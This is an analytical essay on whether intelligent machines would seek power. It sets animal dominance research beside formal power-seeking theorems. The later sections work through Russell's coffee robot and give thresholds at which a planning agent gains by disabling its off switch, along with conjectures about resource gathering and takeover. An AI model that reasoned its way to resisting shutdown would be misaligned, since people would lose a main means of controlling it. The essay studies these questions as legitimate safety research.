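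The Kenyan elephants had a clear rank order, based mostly on age. In Sri Lanka, the pattern of wins and losses between individuals was no more orderly than chance. Older females there still tended to win, but younger ones beat them in 19% of interactions, compared with 8% in Kenya.

African elephants are also intelligent, so intelligence doesn't explain the difference. De Silva and colleagues think the reason is ecological. The Sri Lankan park gets about four times as much rain as the Kenyan reserves, the rain is more predictable, and no predator there seriously threatens elephants. A female who doesn't want to submit to another can leave and feed elsewhere. The groups are therefore loose, which may be why the hierarchy is weak.

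Chelliah, a scientist quoted in Mongabay's *Asian elephant herds lack clear matriarchs, strict hierarchies* (2016), objected that elephants might settle their ranks through chemical signals, slight changes of posture or sounds too low for people to hear. This is hard to rule out, but De Silva and colleagues think a strong hidden hierarchy is unlikely because the females spent little time together and so had little chance to exchange such signals.

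In the dry season, the Kabini reservoir in southern India recedes and exposes a strip of grassland with at least about three times as much grass as the nearby forest, and many elephants gather there. For *Do food distribution and competitor density affect agonistic behaviour*, Gautam and Vidya (2023) watched 92 encounters between females of different clans, and 84 of them involved threats, shoving or other contests. An earlier researcher who followed three clans of the same species for three years in a neighbouring forest saw only one such encounter.

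Engineers dammed the river in the early 1970s. Four decades is much too short for elephants to evolve a new instinct, so the females must already have been able to compete like this when it was worthwhile. Gautam and Vidya call the behaviour a flexible response to a new environment.

A simple explanation based on food doesn't fit all of their results, though. Contests between clans were more frequent when more clans were present, but not where the grass was more plentiful. Contests within clans were also common, yet the rank order within clans remained weak. The Sri Lankan park also has grassland around a reservoir, but the females there fight much less, and nobody has explained why.

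LeCun and Zador say male elephants "frequently fight for dominance". *Males have more aggressive and less sociable personalities than females* found that males in a semi-captive population had more aggressive personalities than females. But in *Social Behavior and Group Formation in Male Asian Elephants (Elephas maximus)*, researchers saw wild males behave aggressively towards other elephants only about once in eleven hours. Aggression was uncommon even during musth, a periodic state in which a male's testosterone rises enormously. The researchers suggest that musth helps males join groups of females, and fighting would make that harder.

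### Orangutans and other solitary animals

Male orangutans try to dominate each other. LeCun had said that orangutans, which mostly live alone, don't try to dominate, and he used this as evidence that instrumental motives are weak. Some adult males, called flanged males, have large cheek pads. *Flanged males have higher reproductive success in a completely wild orangutan population* (Scott, Banes and colleagues, 2024) describes encounters at Gunung Palung in Borneo in which a second male approached a male and female who were together. The first male lost his place in 60% of these encounters if he had no cheek pads, and in 10% if he was flanged. No flanged male lost his place to a male without cheek pads.

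Such meetings are rare. The same researchers saw six interactions between flanged males in 3,434 hours. *Reproductive success of Bornean orangutan males* (van Noordwijk, LaBarge and colleagues, 2023) reports 132 hostile interactions between identified males in 15 years at Tuanan, also in Borneo. But the fights can be serious. *Possible Male Infanticide in Wild Orangutans and a Re-evaluation of Infanticide Risk* reports that at Gunung Palung, 81% of the males that researchers had followed for at least five days had wounds from other orangutans.

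The value of winning also varies from place to place. At Tuanan, flanged males often changed rank, and dominance poorly predicted which males fathered young. Males there range so widely that none can keep the others away from the females for long. By contrast, *Variation in developmental arrest among male orangutans* describes how a locally dominant male on Sumatra can stay with a fertile female for weeks and have almost all the matings.

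In *Female-Female Competition in Bornean Orangutans*, Knott, Beaudrot and colleagues (2008) drew on more than 22,300 hours of observation and found that females actively avoid one another. Each female shares her core area less than the rest of her range, and there is some preliminary evidence that females defend these core areas.

The European robin in winter is a clearer case of a loner that fights. Males and females hold separate territories, and each bird tries to drive out every other robin. A robin has no rank because it has no group, but it will fight an intruder over its hedge.

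Solitary animals therefore weaken LeCun's argument. Dominating a neighbour is useful mainly to an animal that will meet the neighbour again and wants the same things. An orangutan who spends most of her time alone would gain little from outranking anyone, so we shouldn't expect her to try, even if she responds strongly to what is useful. Robins do fight, and they gain a food supply by it, but this doesn't prove that instrumental motives are strong, because natural selection may have wired territorial aggression into them directly. To test LeCun's claim, we would need an animal that understood that dominating others would help it, had no instinct to do so, and could choose. Orangutans may be clever enough, but nobody has shown that dominance would be useful to the ones who don't seek it.

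### Testosterone

LeCun and Zador suggest that the search for dominance is more closely linked to testosterone than to intelligence. Testosterone does predict rank in some birds, as Strauss and colleagues note. But Schjelderup-Ebbe first described the pecking order in hens, and spotted hyenas inherit their rank from their mothers. Among primates, female and male hierarchies have a similar structure, according to *Dominance hierarchies are structured similarly in females and males across primate groups*. Female elephants have a clear rank order in Kenya and hardly any in Sri Lanka, and testosterone can't be the main reason unless their hormones differ in some way that nobody has reported.

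In people, testosterone is only weakly linked to aggression. Geniole and colleagues combined the results of many studies in *Is testosterone linked to human aggression?* (2020). The correlation between a person's normal testosterone level and aggression was about 0.05, which accounts for about 0.3% of the differences in aggression between people. In experiments that gave people testosterone, the average effect on aggression was about as small and could have been due to chance.

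Aggression is only one way to seek status, though, and testosterone might encourage others. In *Prejudice and truth about the effect of testosterone on human bargaining behaviour* (2010), Eisenegger and colleagues gave women either testosterone or a placebo before a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The women who had taken testosterone made fairer offers, but those who believed they had taken it made less fair offers, whether or not they had. The researchers suggest that a rejected offer is a small humiliation, which people who care about their standing will try to avoid.

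If that is right, testosterone may make people care more about status without making them domineering. This would still support LeCun and Zador's broader point that biology can make a creature care about status when intelligence alone would not. It would give much less support to the idea that testosterone explains who seeks power.

### Are people who seek power less intelligent?

The article also claims that people who seek power are "rarely the smartest among us". For decades, nearly all young men in Sweden took ability tests when they were called up for military service. In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues linked the results to records of local and national politicians. They found that, on average, the politicians were significantly more intelligent than the population they represented. This was true even after accounting for family background, so a privileged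 upbringing doesn't fully explain the difference.

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used the same kind of tests to study chief executives in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018). The typical chief executive of a large Swedish company scored well above average for cognitive ability, but about one man in six (17%) did at least as well.

Read literally, the article is correct, since most powerful people are not the very cleverest, but intelligence and power are still related. These studies measured people who had already obtained power, and voters and company boards may reject less able candidates. The results therefore don't show whether clever people want power more or are just better at getting it. Bostrom's argument requires only that they are better at getting it.

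### Why people want power

Psychologists have long treated the wish for power as a motive in its own right. David McClelland and his followers measured it by asking people to make up stories about pictures, then counting how often the characters tried to influence or impress others. People's scores differ a good deal, which suggests that some find influence more rewarding than others do.

Lammers, Stoker and colleagues studied what people hope to get from power in *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* (2016). A promotion, for example, lets you tell more people what to do and leaves fewer people who can tell you what to do. Across nine studies, people wanted power more if they saw it as freedom from other people's control, but not if they saw it as influence over others. Gaining autonomy satisfied the desire for power, but gaining influence didn't.

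People may be more willing to tell a psychologist that they want independence than that they enjoy giving orders, so the result may overstate the desire for independence. Still, it suggests that many people who want power have no strong dominance drive and just want to pursue their own plans without interference. Russell gives much the same reason for his coffee robot to disable its off switch. Unlike the robot, a person can have enough autonomy and stop wanting more.

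Animals and people can also gain influence without force. Strauss and colleagues describe research on prestige, which people gain through knowledge or skill that others value, and on leverage, which an animal has when it controls something that others can't take by force. A machine that people depended on for expert advice could have a great deal of both without threatening anyone.

### What this tells us about planners

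LeCun and Zador are right that intelligence and dominance can occur separately. Wasps and crustaceans form rank orders with very small brains, while Sri Lankan elephants, though intelligent, have almost no rank order. The designer of an intelligent machine therefore has no biological reason to think that it must have a dominance drive.

Even in a well-studied species, it is difficult to tell a drive to dominate from a habit of fighting for food. Using animals to predict how a particular machine will behave is much harder, because natural selection shaped animals' appetites over millions of years.

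If two robots built to LeCun's design shared a warehouse with one charger, one might block the charger so that it never had to wait, and the other might learn to keep away. A biologist watching them would record a dominance relationship. Studies of elephants or orangutans could not establish whether this would happen, because it would depend on how much waiting hindered each robot, how far ahead it planned, and whether its objective penalised getting in the other's way.

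## What do the theorems on power-seeking prove?

If we know a robot's exact options and rewards, we can calculate whether it will block a charger. Turner and colleagues needed a more general answer to clarify the dispute about power-seeking, so they asked what the best behaviour would be for an enormous variety of reward functions. In their model, a reward function assigns a number to each state, with no special bonus for surviving or for outranking anyone.

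### A world with eight states

The main example is a world with eight states. The agent starts in a state where it can switch itself off, enter the left room or enter the right room, and it can't undo this choice. Each room has an entrance, a front corner and a back corner. In the right room, the agent can stay in either corner for as long as it likes or move between them. In the left room, it can stay only in the front corner, because if it visits the back corner, it has to return to the front at the next step.

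POWER, their average of how well an agent could do from a given state, has an exact formula. For a state s and a discount rate γ,

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can expect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent can no longer change it. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining total into a weighted average per step, so POWER doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

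Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent that is off receives the same reward at every step, and that reward averages 1/2. An agent in a corner of the right-hand room can pick whichever corner has the higher reward and stay there. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

In the left-hand room, an agent in the front corner can spend the next step in whichever corner has the higher reward, which averages 2/3. Whatever it chooses, it will be in the front corner at the step after that, where the reward averages 1/2. The pattern then repeats, with later rewards discounted.

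| Where the agent is | POWER | POWER at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Left-hand room, front corner | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.59 |
| Right-hand room, either corner | 2/3 | 0.67 |

These numbers depend on how the rewards are drawn. If only the off state ever carried a reward, it would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a comparison that didn't depend on a single guess about the agent's rewards.

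### What "most reward functions" means

The theorems define "most reward functions" by shuffling a reward function, so that the same numbers go to different states. A choice counts as better for most reward functions if, whichever function you start with, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour that choice as favour the alternative. Shuffled versions that favour neither are ignored. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because an even split is enough. But when one choice offers strictly more options than the other, the theorems also rule out the reverse claim, that the choice with fewer options is better for most reward functions.

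A reward function that gives one point for a single state and nothing for the other seven has eight shuffled versions, one for each state that could carry the point. Suppose γ = 1, which here means that the agent cares only about its average reward over an endless future. In the one version that rewards being off, the agent should switch itself off. In the four that reward a corner, it should stay on and go to that corner. The other three reward the starting point or an entrance, which the agent passes through at most once, so whether it stays on makes no difference to the average.

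The general proof uses the same kind of swap. It starts with any reward function for which switching off is the single best choice, and exchanges the reward for being off with the reward for a corner of the right-hand room. The agent then does best by going to that corner and staying there. So every reward function that makes shutdown the best choice has a counterpart that makes staying on the best choice. Many reward functions that make staying on best have no counterpart that makes shutdown best, because after the swap the agent would still do best in some other corner.

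This result holds in any world where an agent that is shut off stays in one state forever, while an agent that stays on could settle in any of several others. In the video game *Pac-Man*, for example, a player who runs into a ghost can't leave the "game over" screen, while a player who avoids it could still reach thousands of other endings. Most ways of assigning rewards to the endings make it best to avoid the ghost, though few of them resemble the game's normal scoring.

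The theorem doesn't depend on shutdown being bad. It equally implies that a robot will tend not to stay forever in the exact centre of a room. The robot can still pass through the centre, but it tends to avoid shutdown altogether because it can't leave that state.

The tendency can also be fairly mild. In the eight-state world, if each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, switching off is the best choice for about 24% of reward functions at γ = 1. Keeping options open can also be harmless. Turner and colleagues point out that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it would reduce the number of things it could do later.

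### Where the discount rate matters

At γ = 0 the tendency disappears. The agent then considers only the reward for the next state, so the corners, which it can reach only later, don't affect its choice. Each of its three choices leads to exactly one next state. If the rewards are drawn in the same way for every state, the agent is as likely to switch itself off as to enter either room.

For γ between 0 and 1, the result depends on which choices Turner and colleagues compare. The right-hand room contains an exact copy of the left-hand room, plus the chance to stay in the back corner, so going right beats going left for most reward functions at every such γ. The same argument doesn't work for shutdown, because an agent that stays on has to pass through an entrance, where the reward may be poor. At γ = 1 this doesn't matter, since one poor step has no effect on an endless average.

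The paper also proves that POWER changes smoothly with the discount rate γ. An action that gains strictly more POWER at γ = 1 therefore also does so at rates close enough to 1. The paper leaves to later work a proof that the same holds for the chance that the action is optimal.

That gap matters because an action can bring more POWER and still be less likely to be the best choice. In one of their examples, one action leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with POWER of 2/3, yet the first is optimal only one time in three.

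A one-way corridor with three rooms, A, B and C, shows how this can happen. The agent can settle in any room but can't go back. It can reach all three rooms if it enters at A, but only two if it enters at B. Suppose it is very patient but would still rather have its reward a little sooner. It will then enter at A only if it likes A best, because otherwise going through A delays its reward. There is a one in three chance that it likes A best.

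### Agents that don't find the best policy

Real agents rarely find the best policy in a complicated world, so POWER can exaggerate what they are able to do. Turner and colleagues note that one possible policy is to pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say you have the power to win the lottery.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. Its theorem assumes only that the agent is "retargetable", meaning that someone could redirect it from one set of results to another by rearranging a setting such as its reward function.

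Turner and Tadepalli use a simplified Pac-Man with three possible endings, in which he dies, eats a cherry or eats an apple. If the endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 points, there are six ways to assign the points. Death is worth the most in two of them and a fruit in the other four. For each assignment that leads Pac-Man to choose death, two swaps would lead him to choose a fruit instead, since death can trade points with either fruit. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if there are always n such swaps, and they all produce different assignments, then at least n times as many assignments lead to survival as to death.

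The theorem covers some crude agents. One ignores its rewards and picks an ending at random, so it survives two times in three. Another has a dial numbered 1 to 6 and dies only if the dial is set to 1. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that chooses death at every setting, because that agent isn't retargetable.

These examples make the result more general, but they also show how little "power-seeking" can mean. The random chooser isn't trying to live, but it usually survives because most endings involve survival. The theorem describes which outcomes are common across settings and doesn't require any motive, whether a dominance drive or an instrumental goal.

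LeCun's planner would be highly retargetable, since engineers could give it almost any objective. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful. But their theorem counts all the objectives engineers could give a machine, while LeCun is talking about the few that engineers would choose.

### Goals that fit the training

Training rules out many goals that a simple count would include, so *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only the goals that would make an agent behave just as it did in training.

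An agent's behaviour in training is usually consistent with more than one goal. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Its behaviour in training didn't show whether it had learned to reach the coin or the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar suppose that a trained agent arrives in a situation unlike any it has met, where one of its possible actions would shut it down. The agent has never visited any of the states ahead of it, so its training doesn't limit how much it values them. Swapping the value a goal gives to being shut down with the value it gives to another of these new states therefore doesn't change how well the goal fits the training.

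In their model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect the reward for some other states again and again. Let n be the number of reachable states that the agent could revisit often enough for its visits, after discounting, to add up to more than one. For every goal that favours shutdown, at least n others favour avoiding it. The share of goals that lead the agent to avoid shutdown is therefore at least

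n/(n + 1)

This is 90% if n is 9, and 99% if n is 99.

The discount rate affects the result by changing n. If the agent reaches a state on its k-th step and then stays there, its discounted visits to that state add up to γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.5, this total is more than one only if the state is a single step away. At γ = 0.9, it is more than one for states up to 22 steps away, and at γ = 0.99, for states up to 459 steps away. An agent that cares more about the future therefore has more reasons to stay on, across the goals it might have learned.

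The result depends on these assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal in training, which works like a reward function, and it acts optimally for that goal.
- The goal is a random draw from all the goals that fit the training.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No state has a negative reward.
- The discount rate is high enough for at least one state to qualify.
- The agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it visited in training.

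Krakovna and Kramar describe these assumptions as simplifications and hope that others will relax them. Some are demanding. For example, a household robot would have to be somewhere from which it could never return to a familiar kitchen. The assumption that rewards are never negative also matters for LeCun's planner, which minimises costs. If every step of work had a cost and being off had none, the planner might do best by shutting down.

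The assumption that goals are drawn at random is the hardest to accept, because two goals can fit the same training equally well without being equally likely to result from it. In the game CoinRun, training left open which goal the agent would learn, but the agent still learned something simple and closely related to its task.

### Comparing options without counting states

Tarsney wanted a more general account of power, partly because Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* had raised doubts about the earlier theorems. Tarsney's agent moves through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events that ends in a set of final outcomes. It gives each outcome a value and takes the branch with the highest expected value. All we know about these values is that they aren't all equal.

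An agent's power at any point in the tree consists of the probabilities it could bring about, such as a 70% chance of one outcome and a 30% chance of another. If one branch offers everything another does and more, the agent can't do worse by taking it and may do better. Tarsney proves that a randomly chosen agent is more likely to take the branch with more power. If that branch widens the agent's options in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to take it, and would even accept a small risk of something bad to get it.

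Survival fits this description fairly well. A dead agent can't affect anything, so it has only one option. A living agent could get much the same result by doing nothing, so it has that option and usually others too. Tarsney admits that this involves some idealisation, because doing nothing isn't quite the same as being off. For example, people might smash a robot that refused to shut down, even if it then did nothing.

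In most real choices, each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence. With ten possible outcomes, it works like this:

- **Ruling out one outcome.** The agent removes whichever outcome it likes least, and the other nine each have a probability of 1/9.
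- **Boosting one outcome.** The agent raises the probability of its favourite to 1/4, and the other nine each have a probability of 1/12.

Suppose the agent is easy to please and values nine outcomes at 1 and the tenth at 0. Ruling out the bad outcome guarantees it a value of 1, while boosting a good one gives it an expected value of only about 0.92. An agent hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0. It would expect about 0.11 from ruling out one of those nine and 0.25 from boosting its favourite. We can't say which option brings more power until we know whether the agent is easy or hard to please.

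It is easier to predict whether an agent would seek power if it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would be useful to an agent whether or not it is easy to satisfy. Tarsney thinks that most agents with this chance would be tempted to seek power, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. He is less confident about predicting what machines would do in a world like ours, where nobody can hope for anything like absolute power and seeking power is risky.

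### From shutdown to takeover

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad argues that the theorems don't show that machines would pursue power to catastrophic lengths. He makes three criticisms of the work by Turner and colleagues.

He objects that the theorems prove something about shutdown, while the fear is about takeover. A machine's resistance to shutdown gives us no reason to think that it would try to take over, though it would help to explain why people couldn't stop a machine that was already trying. More POWER puts an agent in a better position to achieve whatever goals it has, which could include saving the whales.

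Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when the discount rate γ is close to 1. They write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER leads an agent to disempower others.

One person can gain power without anyone else losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who will all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggests. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing the others' power. They come into conflict only if they want different toppings and won't give way.

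A machine that wants to stay on is in this sort of conflict with anyone who wants to switch it off. If the machine won, people would lose one of their main means of control, though Thorstad is right that this falls well short of taking over the world.

### Dreamland

Thorstad also argues that engineers could easily avoid the problem. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless happening inside the machine, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the reasoning that showed that most reward functions favour staying on now shows that most favour entering Dreamland.

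Perhaps machines really would go to a Dreamland, in which case engineers could make them safe by building one. Or perhaps a sophisticated machine would regard a thousand ways of counting sheep as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with this second answer, but points out that it undermines the original theorem, because if a thousand similar states are worth no more to the machine than one, we can't use the number of states to predict that it will avoid shutdown.

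This is a serious problem because the number of states depends on how the modeler divides up the world. The same problem affects Krakovna and Kramar's n.

Tarsney's approach suggests a partial reply. A machine outside Dreamland could presumably count sheep too, so staying outside would offer everything that Dreamland offers and more, however many states Dreamland contains. If this reply is right, freedom is still usually worth having, but we can't infer from it what share of machines would choose freedom.

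### Goals that an agent could have had

Thorstad's remaining criticism is of the shuffling itself. Suppose he could help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. The swapped numbers would describe someone who thinks robbing her is mildly good and helping her is terrible, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person.

He then adds blackmail and murder to the list, with values of −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four outcomes, 18 now make some crime the best choice. Yet having more crimes available doesn't make Thorstad more likely to commit one. Similarly, a trained machine needn't be likely to have a goal that favours avoiding shutdown just because many shuffled goals do.

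Turner and colleagues anticipated some of this. They noted that some shuffled versions might be more likely than others in practice, and that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they said it may still be hard to specify one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. This is plausible, but it is a claim about engineering that doesn't follow from the theorems.

Krakovna and Kramar's result is a better reply, because they shuffle only the values of states that the agent never met in training. But people apply what they have learned to new cases. A man brought up not to rob old ladies will probably not rob old men either, even if nobody ever mentioned old men. To know whether a machine would do the same, we would have to study how training generalises. The theorem instead treats the values of the new states as a random draw.

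### Turner's change of mind

Turner used to draw much stronger conclusions from his own work. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He thought there was about a 70% chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years unless the field of AI changed course.

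Two years later, in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* ("x-risk" means existential risk), Turner (2024) joked that he was something of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments because he had written two papers of them. He regretted spending thousands of hours on theorems about power-seeking.

He had come to think he had misunderstood what rewards do. In the most useful modern methods, a reward mainly controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network, so we may learn little about how the trained system will behave by studying the best policy for its reward function.

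He also rejected the step from "more possible systems have this property" to "training will probably produce a system that has it". His essay gives the example of a network that researchers trained on 992 of the 100 million possible sums of two numbers with up to four digits. Among the rules that give the right answers to all 992, those that get most of the other sums wrong vastly outnumber those that get most of them right. Networks still learn to answer new sums correctly.

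Turner used this example against a different argument, that training will tend to produce AIs that secretly scheme against people. But it applies just as well to Krakovna and Kramar's random draw. If training picked at random among all the rules that fit the training data, networks would never learn to add.

None of this refutes the mathematics. Turner also still worries about AI, for example about people who turn models into agents and give them large projects. He has said elsewhere that the theorems are still interesting for agents that plan with an internal utility function.

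That description fits LeCun's planner better than it fits a language model. But if engineers can read the planner's objective, they could examine the objective they chose, which would be more useful than studying the whole range they might have written.

### What is proved and what is not

These researchers have proved, within their models, that:

- An agent can have reason to avoid shutdown even if its reward function contains no special bonus for survival or rank.
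- If shutdown is one inescapable state among several places to settle, and only the long-run average reward matters, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. This counts every shuffled version equally.
- Similar tendencies hold for many agents that don't act optimally, provided that they are retargetable.
- If a trained agent's goal is a random draw from those that fit its training, and Krakovna and Kramar's other assumptions hold, at least n/(n + 1) of the possible goals lead it to avoid shutdown in a new situation.
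- A random agent is more likely to choose an option that includes everything another offers and more, but many pairs of options can't be ranked by power without knowing more about its goals.

They conjecture that:

- Patient, optimal agents will tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.
- The main conclusions will extend to trained systems that see only part of their surroundings.
- More capable training methods will be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

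The theorems don't address:

- Which objectives engineers will choose, or which goals training will actually produce.
- How much an agent would give up or risk for the sake of power.
- When an agent can gain power only by taking it from people.
- Whether a particular safeguard term would outweigh the advantage of staying on.

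## How far ahead must an agent plan before survival matters to it?

The theorems show that patience matters, but not how far ahead a particular robot must plan before it would disable its off switch. We can work this out for Russell's coffee robot.

### The coffee robot in numbers

Suppose the coffee is T steps away and is worth 1 on delivery. At each step, someone switches the robot off for good with probability p. The robot can spend one step disabling the switch before it sets out, and nobody can switch it off during that step. Each step of delay multiplies the value of the coffee by the discount rate γ.

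If the robot ignores the switch, it has to survive T steps, so the plan is worth

γ^T × (1 − p)^T

If it disables the switch first, it is certain to deliver the coffee, but one step later. That plan is worth

γ^(T+1)

Dividing both by γ^T shows that disabling the switch is the better plan when

γ > (1 − p)^T

The left side is the share of the coffee's value that remains after one extra step of delay. The right side is the robot's chance of surviving the trip with the switch working.

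Let p be 0.01 and γ be 0.95, so that each step of delay reduces the coffee's value by 5%. The robot has a 95.1% chance of surviving a five-step trip, so it does slightly better by setting off at once. Its chance of surviving a six-step trip is 94.1%, so it should disable the switch first. Disabling the switch brings only a tiny gain at six steps (0.698 against 0.692), but at twenty steps the coffee is worth 0.341 with the switch disabled and 0.293 without, or about 16% more.

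This table gives the shortest trip, in steps, for which disabling the switch pays.

| Discount rate γ | 10% chance of shutdown per step | 1% chance | 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 69 | 693 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 11 | 106 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 6 | 52 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row is Russell's claim in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. At γ = 1, a delay doesn't reduce the value of the coffee, so any risk of shutdown justifies taking time to disable the switch. The claim also holds when γ is below 1 if the robot can disable the switch without losing time. But a robot that loses something by waiting will accept a small enough risk. If γ is 0.95 and the coffee is five steps away, it leaves the switch alone as long as the chance of shutdown is no more than about 1% per step.

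However impatient the robot is, disabling the switch is the better plan if the trip is long enough. But the advantage may be too small to matter. At γ = 0.5, coffee that is 69 steps away is worth less than a billionth of a billionth of a coffee now, so almost any other consideration, such as a small penalty for touching the switch, would determine what the robot does.

### Plans that stop too soon

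The robot can find out that disabling the switch helps only if it looks at least T + 1 steps ahead, because that plan takes T + 1 steps to deliver the coffee. If it looks exactly T steps ahead, going directly delivers the coffee, while disabling the switch first leaves it one step short, so the robot sets off at once. If it looks fewer than T steps ahead, neither plan reaches the coffee, and the switch makes no difference to the total.

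Real planners usually get some credit for moving closer to the goal, which changes the calculation. Suppose the coffee is far away, the robot earns a point for each step of progress within its horizon, and the chance of shutdown is again 1% per step. A robot that looks 13 steps ahead expects to cover 12.1 steps if it ignores the switch and 12 if it disables it. At 14 steps, disabling the switch becomes very slightly better. So a robot can have a reason to protect itself before it can foresee finishing the job, but it still has to look well beyond the next few steps.

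### After the coffee arrives

LeCun's first reply to Russell was that the robot's motive to survive disappears once it has made the delivery. In this model he is right, because no reward remains after that and the robot does equally well whether it is on or off.

But the robot decided what to do about the switch before it set out. If it disabled the switch then, the switch stays disabled after the delivery, and the robot has no reason to repair it. In Russell's version the button switches off a person, who doesn't come back when the coffee arrives. LeCun's reply therefore works only if the task ends and the robot could do nothing lasting to protect itself in the meantime. It doesn't help during the task, which might last a minute for a cup of coffee or years for a research project. It also doesn't help if the robot has a standing order for coffee every morning, because there is always another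 delivery to make.

The sums also assume that the robot chooses its actions by comparing their later results. *Fetch The Coffee!*, an essay written in response to the debate, says Russell's example brings to mind two very different machines. One is the "Javan Roomba", a cup holder on wheels whose programmers have settled nearly everything in advance. The other is the "Promethean Servant", which nobody trained to fetch coffee and which could just as well take an order to cure Alzheimer's disease. As one commenter noted, the Roomba is not a farsighted reward maximiser. It would leave its off switch alone however long the trip was, because it never considers disabling it.

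LeCun said in the debate that essentially no AI system of 2019 was autonomous. Engineers trained systems in advance to optimise an objective, and the systems then carried out their tasks without regard to it. He knew of no good design for a machine that could invent new strategies for meeting an objective in the real world. He and his colleagues have since been trying to build one.

### How far current planners look

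The robot planner in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) still plans only one step ahead, and the arm can move about 13 centimetres in that step. The planner takes 16 seconds to choose the step. After the arm moves, the system observes the scene again and chooses another.

Planning further ahead is hard because prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. A robot with ten possible actions at each step would have 100,000 five-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans to choose from.

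Picking up a cup and putting it somewhere else requires planning more than one step ahead, so people did part of the planning for the robot. They gave it three pictures to work towards in order: the gripper holding the cup, the cup near its destination, and the cup in place. The robot spent four steps on the first, ten on the second and four on the third, and succeeded in 80% of trials.

A newer system does not use the intermediate pictures. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that plans five steps ahead towards one picture of the finished task, carries out two of the steps, and then plans again. The largest model grasped an object in 67% of trials but picked one up and placed it correctly in only 27%.

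This model also predicts a single future for each plan, rather than several with probabilities attached. It is trained to stay close to what usually happens, so its predictions would probably leave out a 1% chance of shutdown. A robot using this model might foresee a shutdown only if it saw someone reaching for the switch.

In a simulated test that closely resembles Russell's example, Zholus and colleagues placed an appliance, usually a coffee machine, between the arm and its target. An arm that always takes the step that brings it closest to the target gets stuck behind the machine. To get around it, the planner has to choose movements that bring little or no immediate progress but make success possible later. Disabling an off switch has the same structure. Larger models reliably did better on this task when they were trained on ten-step predictions, but not when they were trained to predict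 only two steps at a time.

So it would be hard to keep robots from protecting themselves just by making them unable to plan ahead, because a robot arm that can't plan a path around a coffee machine isn't much use in a kitchen.

### How a short plan can serve a distant goal

Engineers can also build a planner that responds to distant results without predicting every step that leads to them. Its effective horizon, meaning how far into the future results can affect its choices, is then longer than the plan it works out.

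One method is to add an estimate of everything that will happen after the plan ends. A chess program does this when it looks several moves ahead and scores the resulting position. The critic in LeCun's design estimates future costs in a similar way.

Suppose a coffee robot plans only three steps ahead when the coffee is twenty steps away, with a chance p = 0.01 of being switched off at each step and a discount factor γ = 0.95. If it sets off at once, its three-step plan ends with 17 risky steps left. If it disables the switch first, the plan ends with 18 safe steps left. If the robot accurately estimates the value of these end positions, the first plan is worth 0.293 and the second 0.341, the same values it would get by planning all the way to the coffee, so it disables the switch.

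The estimate usually comes from experience, so a critic trained without any shutdowns would have no basis for rating a disabled switch above a working one. *VJEPA* (2026) describes a related method called value-guided planning, in which researchers shape the model's internal representation so that the distance between a state and the goal reflects the state's value. A short plan that reduces this distance can then account for the rest of the route.

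*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, tested layered planning on a simulated four-legged "ant" that had to cross a maze. The bottom layer predicts 5 moments of simulated time at once, the middle layer 10 and the top layer 20. The top layer plans a rough route to the goal and passes the first state on that route down as a subgoal. The middle layer plans how to reach that state and passes down a nearer subgoal. The bottom layer then works out how to move the legs.

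An ordinary planner that looked as far as 23 predictions ahead, or 115 moments, reached the goal in 18% of trials. The three-layer planner reached it in 73% of trials with less computing, even though its top layer looked at most five predictions ahead, or 100 moments. Adding a fourth layer didn't improve the results further.

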